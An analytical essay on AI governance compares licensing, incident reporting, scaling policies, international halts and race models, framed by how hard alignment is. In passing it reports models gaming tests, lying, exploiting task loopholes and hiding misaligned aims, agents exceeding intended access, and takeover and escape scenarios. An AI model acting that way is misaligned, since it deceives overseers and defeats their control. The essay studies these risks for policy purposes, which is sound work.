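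Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. For someone who holds both beliefs, a good record of repairs in 2026 is only weak evidence that engineers could repair a system more capable than they are.

An agency with licensing power can refuse a model that nobody can repair. Detection can therefore help even without a repair, but only while the government, the public and the companies losing money accept the refusal. In the version of the rule where someone acts on 95% of results, interventions still fix 12% of the models that no known method would have helped. If the agency blocks the other 88%, and one block in five lasts until researchers find a solution, the third probability rises from 12% to about 30%, and the share of unsolved-alignment risk removed rises from 7% to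 17%. That share would be 57% if every block lasted.

So the value of licensing to a pessimist depends heavily on how long a refusal would last, which is a question about politics.

### What reports are good for

A reporting rule has an effect only when a government, a rival company or the public uses the reported evidence to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done.

One technical benefit of a reporting rule could be better detection across the industry. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to build a test, and a newer model then did far better on it. If companies had to share the details of such incidents, other developers could build similar tests. This might help a good deal with faults that engineers know how to fix.

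Reporting can also work politically, by persuading legislators to pass a law they had rejected or an agency to use a power it already has. Such reports could include disclosures like OpenAI's that, according to IANS, its agents accessed US and Australian government websites in ways the company hadn't intended. The gain is the increase in the later measure's probability multiplied by that measure's efficacy. In the difficulty model, a 30-year halt would remove about half of the agnostic's risk of failing to solve alignment. If incident reports made such a halt ten percentage points more likely, the reporting rule would remove about 5% of that risk, as much as the whole licensing bill does in the worked example. A pessimist who thinks evidence persuades governments might therefore value reporting above a more demanding evaluation mandate.

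Companies and agencies may not respond well to a warning. Mengesha argues that safety policies specify what would count as a warning but not how companies and agencies would respond together, so they would have their first crucial discussions during a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies file plans in advance, stating what they would do in given scenarios and what resources they would commit. Companies could forfeit a bond if they failed to act when the triggers they had declared occurred.

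### Karnofsky's and Christiano's case for standards

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, set out what he called a playbook rather than a plan. In his view, a plan is what people need if failure is nearly certain without one. Karnofsky thought it plausible that aligning AI of roughly human ability would be easy, and also plausible that it would be fiendishly hard. Someone who believes that should look for measures where a little success helps a little and a lot of success helps a lot, and standards with monitoring were one of his four. (Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

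Karnofsky's modest scenario begins with a crude, voluntary standard. If a model seems able to copy itself and survive without human help, the developer must not deploy it or build much bigger models without strong assurances of security and alignment. A few leading companies sign up, and abstaining starts to look bad. The standard has loopholes, and companies can pick a lenient auditor, but Karnofsky thought it would still help because releasing a model that nobody could show to be safe would be more trouble. Companies would have a reason to get more out of weaker models, and anyone who invented a good alignment method would have eager customers.

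In the ambitious scenario, governments hire the people who wrote and audited the voluntary standards and turn their work into law. The United States then enforces the rules abroad, with sanctions or even cyberattacks if necessary. Karnofsky called it a serious risk that standards might slow careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. He also quoted the researcher Carl Shulman on how short a delay might be. If the effective computing power behind AI quadruples every year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources can create the same danger within two years. Shulman thought an extra 3, 6 or 12 months could still matter, since researchers might get alignment to work in that time.

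Karnofsky's argument thus fits the agnostic in the difficulty model, who gains something from every extra bit of work. He didn't put a number on the benefit of standards, but Paul Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good responsible scaling policy, implemented effectively, could cut risk dramatically, "perhaps a 10x reduction".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a responsible scaling policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) as a developer's statement of how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. Christiano was fairly confident that strong signs of dangerous capabilities would be detected before any catastrophe, and thought that realistic requirements would then lead to either adequate protection or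 a pause. His main worry was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

A tenfold reduction means removing 90% of the risk, three times what the specialist expected from the invented bill. In the discussion under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, one commenter called the estimate "wild". The commenter thought outcomes depend largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that the difficulty was unlikely to fall within the range of effort people would normally make. The commenter also thought such policies would probably gain a few years at most, even with near-perfect tests.

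Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", including export controls on countries that held out, and a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. His 10x estimate therefore assumes much more than ordinary rules, as defined here, and is little guide to what a licensing act in one country would do. People who quote it without those conditions make ordinary rules look far stronger than Christiano claimed.

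The two then found what the commenter called "our biggest crux". Christiano estimated that high effort on alignment could be a thousand times greater than low effort, and strongly disagreed that this increase plus a pause of many years would cut the risk only a little. The commenter first guessed that a thousandfold increase would remove about 5% of the risk, then later raised the guess to about 20%.

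Cotton-Barratt's formula shows how large this disagreement is. The agnostic gave half a year's work a 17.5% chance of success. A thousand times as much work has a 92.5% chance, so the chance of failure falls elevenfold, from 82.5% to 7.5%. That is close to Christiano's figure. Someone using the same kind of distribution would have to spread their uncertainty over about 15 orders of magnitude above the present effort to get only a 20% cut from a thousandfold increase. More likely the commenter believed something different, for instance that extra effort stops helping at some point, or that the pause would break down. The commenter mentioned countries that refuse to join or pull out, and open models that people keep improving after their release.

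They also disagreed about testing. Christiano argued that the standards need to return "unsafe" for more than 90% of unsafe systems, but that nobody needs to certify a system as safe. The commenter thought 90% was too low, and pointed out that a stricter standard means a longer pause. The objection is strong if there are many dangerous models. If tests have an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all of ten is only 35%.

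After hearing Christiano's argument and other examples of policies with large effects, the commenter raised their estimate of the benefit from about a 1.15-fold reduction in risk to about 1.25-fold (from removing 13% of the risk to removing 20%), which narrowed the gap between them. The commenter had also forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%, but withdrew that forecast in a March 2026 note without giving a new one. The exchange is one of the clearest cases of informed people tracing a policy disagreement to alignment difficulty, but it involves only two people, and part of their disagreement was about what "very good" meant.

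### What became of the voluntary policies

METR and Christiano both thought that voluntary policies would not be enough. METR expected widespread adoption of good policies to reduce the risk significantly, but called them a first step. Christiano thought that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately, and that voluntary policies would make regulation easier by giving governments something to copy.

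That has partly come true. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies with capability thresholds and commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, as Mengesha describes. California now requires large developers to publish a broadly similar framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices correspond to California's law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The company says its older voluntary policy remains the foundation and in places goes beyond what the law requires. By August it was rewriting its safety rules again, after the incident with the unreleased model.

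Anthropic's voluntary commitments now also let it lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without such safeguards, which Mengesha counts as a relaxation. Anthropic's commitment to stronger safeguards could therefore lapse once one competitor goes ahead, and a voluntary policy cannot stop that competitor. OpenAI now says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop.

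## Why do people who think alignment is very hard expect little from ordinary rules and more from a halt?

MIRI began as a technical research group, but in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities. It now aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it believes that "nothing less than this" will prevent misaligned smarter-than-human systems from destroying humanity. So people who think alignment is very hard can still expect a lot from governance that halts development, even though they expect little from rules that let it continue.

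Two documents from MIRI's Technical Governance Team give the reasoning in most detail. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. (They speak for their team and not for MIRI as a whole.) Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty. Their argument against relying on ordinary rules comes down to four premises:

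1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and finding out may take decades.
2. No test can show that such a system is safe.
3. Whoever builds a misaligned superintelligence loses control of it, however careful they are.
4. Ordinary rules let companies keep working towards one.

### Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence

An automated process trains a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Engineers can't give the model a goal by editing those numbers, and nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. In 2025 people could still fairly easily trick leading models into producing material that developers had tried to block, and models still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks. If companies can't fix these faults while mistakes do little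 harm, they seem unlikely to fix worse ones in a system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to try again.

Regulators don't know how to do it either, as Scher and colleagues point out, so a law would have no working method to require.

Someone can think alignment needs centuries of human work and still expect a solution within fifteen years, because AI systems could do the research. Daniel Kokotajlo leads a forecasting team at the AI Futures Project, which in July 2026 published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers of roughly human ability, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person,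 would finish the work in a few years.

Scher and colleagues grant that using early AI systems for alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. But they worry that these systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that building stronger ones brings back the danger. The early systems must also be either already aligned or controlled tightly enough to do useful work, and it would be hard to know whether either was true. This is a good argument against a company that plans to automate its alignment research in a hurry, but a weaker one against Kokotajlo, who wants to allow years for the work.

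### Tests can't certify it

The previous section described models that behave better when they recognize a test. Kokotajlo argues that a capable misaligned system could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, which would deprive engineers of the feedback they normally learn from. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for a bad test result may act only after a dangerous model exists. It would then have to control everyone who could run a copy, which is much harder than controlling the few companies that can afford to train one.

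Christiano's answer, that a standard only has to catch most unsafe systems and needn't certify any as safe, also applies here. If officials treat every doubtful model as unsafe, bad tests lead to refusals rather than disasters. Scher and colleagues follow much the same principle in their treaty, which limits computing power instead of judging models one by one. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. They differ from Christiano mostly in how many harmless models they would block, and for how long.

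### Whoever builds it loses control

A licensing agency tries to separate responsible developers from irresponsible ones, which is useful only if the responsible ones would succeed at alignment. Barnett and Scher assume they wouldn't. They think it would be about as bad for the United States to reach superintelligence first as for China to do so, because either country's system would probably be misaligned and, if so, would cause extinction.

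One weak point is the assumed speed of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* objected that the essay relies on a very fast jump, and argued that if developers had three years to work with systems near human level, it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over. Barnett and Scher assume only that the jump takes less than a decade, which allows for those three years.

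The AI 2040 scenario uses that interval. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would pause at AI about as able as the best human experts. They would keep it in guarded data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries would watch one another's work. Nobody on the team thinks these measures would hold a superintelligence, but they think AI at some lower level of ability is controllable and can do a huge amount of alignment research. If they are right, the danger of superintelligence doesn't by itself mean that all frontier work must stop now.

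### Ordinary rules let the work continue

Kokotajlo thinks the race with China prevents the United States from making its rules strict enough to solve the problem. He describes a policy called Plan C, in which the country regulates its companies only as much as it can without losing its lead. Such rules can't delay anything by more than a few months, so they end up "nibbling on problems at the edges". Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

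But Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. China would also have more reason to take the offer seriously if the rules were already slowing American companies. If he is right, a domestic law could gain more than six months and make an international deal more likely.

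One anonymous commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement puts the chance of extinction, or of people losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the major labs keep advancing roughly as they have. The commenter also thinks that "merely regulating the research in complicated ways" while it continues wouldn't lower the extinction risk much. The proposed explanation predicts this pair of beliefs, but the commenter is only one person, is blunter than most, and admitted to having only skimmed the scenario.

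### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher rate each of their scenarios on four dangers. Two of these are loss of control, where AI disempowers humanity while pursuing its own goals, and lock-in, where the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
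| US National Project: the US government races to build superintelligence and dominate | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: private companies continue with little intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold one another back by threatening to attack AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher judge that state control reduces misuse, but that only delay reduces the danger from misaligned AI. The National Project involves far more state control than any licensing law. They rate its misuse risk as low because one central authority can impose safeguards and keep models away from terrorists, but they still rate its risk of loss of control as high. Threat of Sabotage contains no safety rules, yet they give it a better rating for loss of control because it slows development.

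These ratings are opinions that Barnett and Scher derived mainly from their own descriptions of the scenarios, so they illustrate the argument but can't confirm it. The table also omits an important scenario, in which a competent agency licenses private companies and can refuse them, which is much stronger regulation than Light-Touch. Barnett and Scher don't assess that scenario directly, but they say in general that they don't expect work on strategies other than a halt to reduce risk substantially, although they consider some of it useful.

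They mainly ask governments for an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world if leaders decide to. They don't ask for an immediate stop to AI development because they see too little political support for it. They argue that people who don't worry about misalignment should want an Off Switch too, because a government that can find and stop a dangerous AI project can also use that ability against terrorists. The invented biosecurity specialist could support it for that reason.

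### What the proposed treaty would do

Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit how much computation is used to train a model. They measure this in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty would prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run.
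- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could do as they liked.

The upper limit is so strict that existing models already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The middle band is in effect a licensing rule. Scher and colleagues therefore see a use for licensing, as long as larger models are banned and the models that need a license are too small to be very dangerous.

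The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. The limit above which training is prohibited is 100 times the limit above which it is monitored. At that rate of progress, a developer could match a model trained at the prohibited limit with an unmonitored training run after a little over four years. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could police the research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, but interviews and whistleblowers seem much less reliable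 than counting chips.

The halt would last until alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems in their field, which could take decades. They say a pause of about five years might still reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. They accept that the treaty would delay the benefits of AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

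### Slow down or stop?

Kokotajlo is about as worried as many supporters of a halt, but he recommends a slowdown. In the AI 2040 scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The deal bars companies from letting AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since signing it.

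The main argument against stopping altogether is that halts don't last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades before lapsing, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Governments might also cheat. The paper estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a government that hid the rest would need more than ten years to reach runaway self-improvement with them. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, until a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous system. For these reasons, the plan aims to get the benefit of the deal within a decade or two.

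One commenter on the announcement proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that if the agreement failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The commenter trusted governments to control factories much more than to judge research. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset while American officials are busy with other complaints. By the time they get anywhere with the Indian regulator, the Europeans and two American companies have probably copied the method. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two. A co-author of the scenario replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as their own plan or better, but that a secret project would gain a bigger advantage in a world without other advanced AI.

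Kokotajlo's greatest fear about his own plan is that regulators will approve a dangerous system. He says anyone who is really afraid of that should prefer to shut everything down. So even a ten-year slowdown relies on regulators, though unusually well-informed ones, to judge whether a system is safe. A licensing agency now would have to make the same kind of judgment in much less time.

A delay can also fail if nobody uses it well. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 role-playing exercises in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. Around ten began with the United States and China willing to make a deal, and these went much better on average. In one of them, the players capped computing power but didn't require openness about research. Few people could work with the AIs, alignment research made little progress, and after several years a new administration removed the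 limits and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks this happened roughly twice. The exercises aren't evidence of how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned, but they suggest ways a government could waste the time it gained.

### Is difficulty the crux for MIRI?

In an online discussion of how MIRI should present its case, a member of its staff wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't expect researchers to fail to solve alignment in time. They also thought MIRI should admit that real progress on alignment would be a reason to be less confident in a shutdown.

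The same person was wary of warning governments about people who misuse superintelligence. A government that believes bad actors could control such a system will conclude that it could too, and may race to build one first. On that view, a policy aimed at misuse could raise the risk from misalignment, an effect left out when the risks from each route are simply added together.

That belief is as much about timing as about the difficulty of alignment. Soares flatly denies that his pessimism comes from the problem being extraordinarily hard technically. He compares it to mastering other scientific fields, except that people probably have to master this one before they have spent long working with the systems it concerns. He loses hope because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts. A survey that asked only how technically difficult alignment is might therefore record him as a moderate.

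Barnett and Scher list more than ten beliefs that would change their plans if wrong. Alignment difficulty is one, but they put the political and technical feasibility of a halt first. Kokotajlo likewise says he might switch to supporting a shutdown if convinced that countries could keep a deal going for decades. Another commenter on the AI 2040 announcement, though, suspected that difficulty was behind the disagreement. This person thought we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to use a long halt to make people more intelligent before trying again. So believing that alignment is hard may explain why someone rejects ordinary rules, but among people who share that belief, the choice between slowing and stopping depends largely on how long they expect governments to cooperate.

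### Difficulty measured against the time available

Barnett and Scher count a 2024 analysis of global governance strategies among the work most similar to their own. The analysis compares three strategies to find which would be best, depending on how hard alignment is and how long it takes before AI can do any remote job as well as a person.

Cooperative development means national and international regulation that favors trustworthy developers and spreads defensive uses of AI. It is the closest of the three to ordinary rules. Strategic advantage means that the United States or an alliance takes over AI development and races to a dominant position. A global moratorium slows or pauses frontier development everywhere. Their preferences were roughly these:

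| Time available | Easy alignment | Moderate difficulty | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Stronger cooperative development, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development, if the time is long enough |

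The middle row fits the proposed explanation well, but the other two fit less well. If there is enough time before powerful AI arrives, the paper favors regulation even for very hard alignment, since researchers might find a solution while the rules are in force. With only a year or two, it says a moratorium might be necessary even if alignment is easy, because governments would have no other way to prepare for misuse and upheaval. Two experts who agree about difficulty could therefore disagree about regulation because one expects powerful AI in 2028 and the other in 2050.

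The table records judgments, not calculations. It assumes that the reader has no prior preference among the three strategies and that all three are possible, although the authors considered a moratorium the hardest to bring about.

It also treats the difficulty of alignment as known. Scher and colleagues argue that because nobody knows how hard the problem is, governments should prepare for a long pause rather than pick the strategy that suits the most likely level of difficulty. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate such a pause.

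Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that alignment is very hard. Under ordinary rules, the risk of catastrophe is 90% if it is very hard and 5% if it isn't, which makes 22% overall. A moratorium lowers the risk to 50% if alignment is very hard, but raises it to 8% if it isn't, because the moratorium could collapse or provoke a conflict. The overall risk is then about 16%, so the moratorium is better even though alignment is probably not very hard. With these risks, it is better as long as the chance that alignment is very hard is above 7%.

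If the moratorium added ten points of risk in the easier case instead of three, the chance of hard alignment would have to be above 20% to favor it. A modest chance of hard alignment therefore favors a moratorium only for someone who thinks the moratorium itself is fairly safe.

### Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's estimates

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar range of five situations, in order of decreasing political will (the letters don't match those in AI 2040). In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled transition. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, there is only the leading company's head start of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power,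 and in Plan E, almost nobody tries. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E.

Kokotajlo thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current racing conditions. According to 80,000 Hours, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopted the AI 2040 plan. AI 2040 gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

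Greenblatt's figures differ by 68 percentage points and Kokotajlo's by at least 35. Neither difference measures the effect of a policy, though both are much larger than any effect the hypothetical licensing bill had.

Kokotajlo's higher figure is for losing control of AI, while his 15% is for a total catastrophe, which could presumably also come from a world war or a pathogen. If so, the 15% includes dangers that the higher figure leaves out, and the plan would reduce the risk of losing control by more than the difference between the two figures.

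A larger problem is that worlds that adopt such a plan also differ in other ways from those that don't. In a hypothetical set of 100 worlds, 20 have governments that are seriously alarmed about AI. Without a slowdown, the risk is 30% in the alarmed worlds, where companies are also more careful, and 80% in the rest. Half of the alarmed worlds adopt a slowdown, which cuts their risk to 15%. Comparing the worlds with a slowdown to all those without one gives risks of 15% and 74%, a difference of 59 points, although the slowdown itself reduced the risk by only 15 points.

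The 68-point gap in Greenblatt's estimates is easily mistaken for the effect of a treaty alone, because each plan also assumes a different level of political will. Where governments cooperate for ten years, companies probably also spend more on safety, guard their models better and listen to their own researchers. Those changes account for some of the gap, and a treaty imposed on reluctant companies might not produce them.

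The bias could also be in the opposite direction if governments act only when things are already going badly. In about four of Kokotajlo's exercises, countries agreed to shut down AI progress and rebuild it slowly because an AI had escaped and was hiding on the internet. A slowdown that begins this way starts with a higher risk than usual, so comparing that world with an ordinary one would make the slowdown look less effective than it was.

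### Effect and chance of adoption

A policy's effect if adopted is separate from its chance of adoption. Suppose the AI 2040 plan would lower the risk by 35 points. With a 5–20% chance of adoption, it lowers the expected risk by about 2 to 7 points. A law that would lower the risk by only 5 points but has a 60% chance of passing lowers the expected risk by 3. An expert could therefore consider the plan seven times as effective as the law if adopted, and still consider the two about equally valuable today.

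Doubts about adoption are common. The critics' arguments in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* begin with the claim that neither America nor China would ever adopt the plan. Kokotajlo himself thinks any major deal with China is unlikely, and that full openness about research is probably even less likely. When such people rate a halt low in a survey, the rating alone doesn't show whether they think it wouldn't work or wouldn't happen.

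People deciding what to work on need to estimate how much their own effort would change either quantity. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, even though he thinks Plan A would leave far less risk. Barnett and Scher also weigh how likely each scenario is against how much good their work could do in it, but they choose the halt because they expect little from improving anything else.

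## Why do people who blame racing and misuse expect more from the same rules?

Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run a classifier, a second AI system that checks its models' output and blocks help with biological weapons. On some models it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that some rivals run classifiers too, but others don't, and no company is required to keep one. He fears a prisoner's dilemma in which each company saves money by dropping its classifier, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if they all drop them.

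Legislators could fix this without new science, because such classifiers already exist and a law can make every company run one. People who blame racing and misuse think much of the risk can be fixed the same way, so they expect more from ordinary rules than MIRI does.

### Why a careful developer takes risks

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of a race to the first powerful AI. It has these parts:

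- There are n teams. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

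A team that takes full precautions loses one point from its score. A talented team can easily make up that point when μ is large, but not when μ is small.

A team with no rivals would choose full safety, since it would finish first anyway and anything less would only add risk. Rivals change the calculation. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and all the teams choose the same s. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

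s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if μ is at least e × n. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

When there are two teams and e and μ both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time, and the winner's AI works half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25.

Now suppose a law makes both teams take full precautions. Both scores fall by the same amount, so each team still wins half the time. The disasters stop, and each team's expected payoff doubles to 0.5. Both teams should want this law, even though neither would take full precautions alone. A company that lobbies for a rule it doesn't yet follow may therefore be sincere.

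In the model, full precautions always work, an assumption MIRI rejects. Suppose instead that an AI built with every known precaution still causes a disaster 60% of the time. The teams choose the same safety level as before, so the risk without a law is 80%. A law requiring full precautions lowers it to 60%, removing a quarter of the risk instead of all of it. Someone who thinks the precautions are poor can therefore accept every step of the racing argument and still expect little from the rule.

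### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that capability matters more than in the example above:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
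| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, so the paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

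More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can make teams less careful. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions, and fewer than it would if it didn't know how close the rival was.

On this model, a law that made companies publish how capable their unreleased AI systems are could make the race worse. Having companies report those capabilities to an agency in confidence would avoid that. So would having them publish their precautions and incidents instead, which is roughly what California requires. But secrecy can also get in the way of the trust that agreements need, as the paper notes.

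### When regulation helps in a race

Not every race model favors regulation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers copy the most successful strategy. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and move faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

Suppose a race is short enough that the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, and unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, they all reach the prize v times as fast, but each keeps it only if there is no setback. The developers as a group are therefore better off if everyone is safe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/v.

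But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, which makes the unsafe strategy tempting even when it hurts the group. Safe strategies spread only when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3v). Regulation is useful between the two limits. With unsafe developers moving 1.5 times as fast, Han and colleagues get these results:

| Chance of a setback | What developers do without rules | Effect of requiring safety |
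|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners, and gain by it | Lowers their average payoff |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners, and lose by it | Raises their average payoff |
| Above 78% | Take precautions anyway | None |

If unsafe developers move twice as fast, the useful range is from 50% to 83%. With more teams, the range extends upwards, and the zone where developers are careful anyway disappears, because a larger field is more likely to contain at least one team that cuts corners. In long races, however, developers can be too cautious for the common good when the risk is fairly low, and a regulator might do better to encourage risk-taking.

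In this model, as in Cotton-Barratt's difficulty model, intervention is most valuable in the middle of the range. I would not apply the 33% limit to catastrophes, though, because the model includes only the developers' gains and losses.

It may be reasonable to accept a 30% chance of losing a company's investment in order to move 1.5 times as fast, but not a 30% chance of killing everyone. Han and colleagues tested setbacks that hit all the racers and found the same result for short races, but their model leaves out people outside the race. Counting them would make regulation useful at much lower levels of risk.

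The 78% limit is also doubtful because developers restrain themselves above it only if they know how high the risk is. A company that faces a 90% risk but believes it is 10% will cut corners, and a rule could still stop it.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes a way to avoid penalizing harmless risk-taking. Developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and only signatories who break it face sanctions. In the paper's model, this leads to good outcomes in every short-race scenario. Companies' current safety policies are weaker because companies can rewrite them.

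None of these models uses data from a real AI race. They explain why a common rule could help, but the size of the benefit depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

### What an attacker needs

Someone without training who wants to start a pandemic needs a model capable of teaching them, a way to get it to help, and the physical materials. Existing controls can make each of these harder to obtain.

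A company can limit access by checking who its customers are or by reserving dangerous abilities for people it trusts, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities.

An attacker who gains access to a model still has to get it to help. Developers train models to refuse, but Amodei concedes that people can trick any model into answering, which is why Anthropic added a classifier. It is meant mainly to block the weeks of step-by-step troubleshooting that an amateur would need, rather than single facts such as a virus's genome, which is already public. Evaluators can test the classifier by trying to break it, and a weak classifier, unlike a misaligned model, has no aims to conceal from them. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that licensed private auditors enforce safeguards of this kind on frontier models.

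The attacker might instead steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and strip out the safeguards. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend ordinary security practices such as multi-factor authentication, automatic screen locks, mandatory penetration tests and programs to catch disloyal insiders. They want security good enough to stop terrorists, but think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible. Doing so, they argue, could take years of extreme effort, and companies would have to remove many of their Chinese researchers, who would take their talent abroad. They also propose licensing sales of high-end chips so that governments know where the chips are.

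Finally, a law could restrict access to materials by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The screening method already exists, but in January 2026 no federal rule required companies to use it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, so a screening law could make a large difference.

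These controls can help even if they wouldn't stop a highly capable adversary. Amodei argues that the ability to make a plague and the wish to release one seldom go together, because people with the necessary education usually have careers and a lot to lose. He worries that AI could give a disturbed loner the skill of a trained virologist. A safeguard that stops only unskilled people would still stop most of the people whom AI makes newly dangerous.

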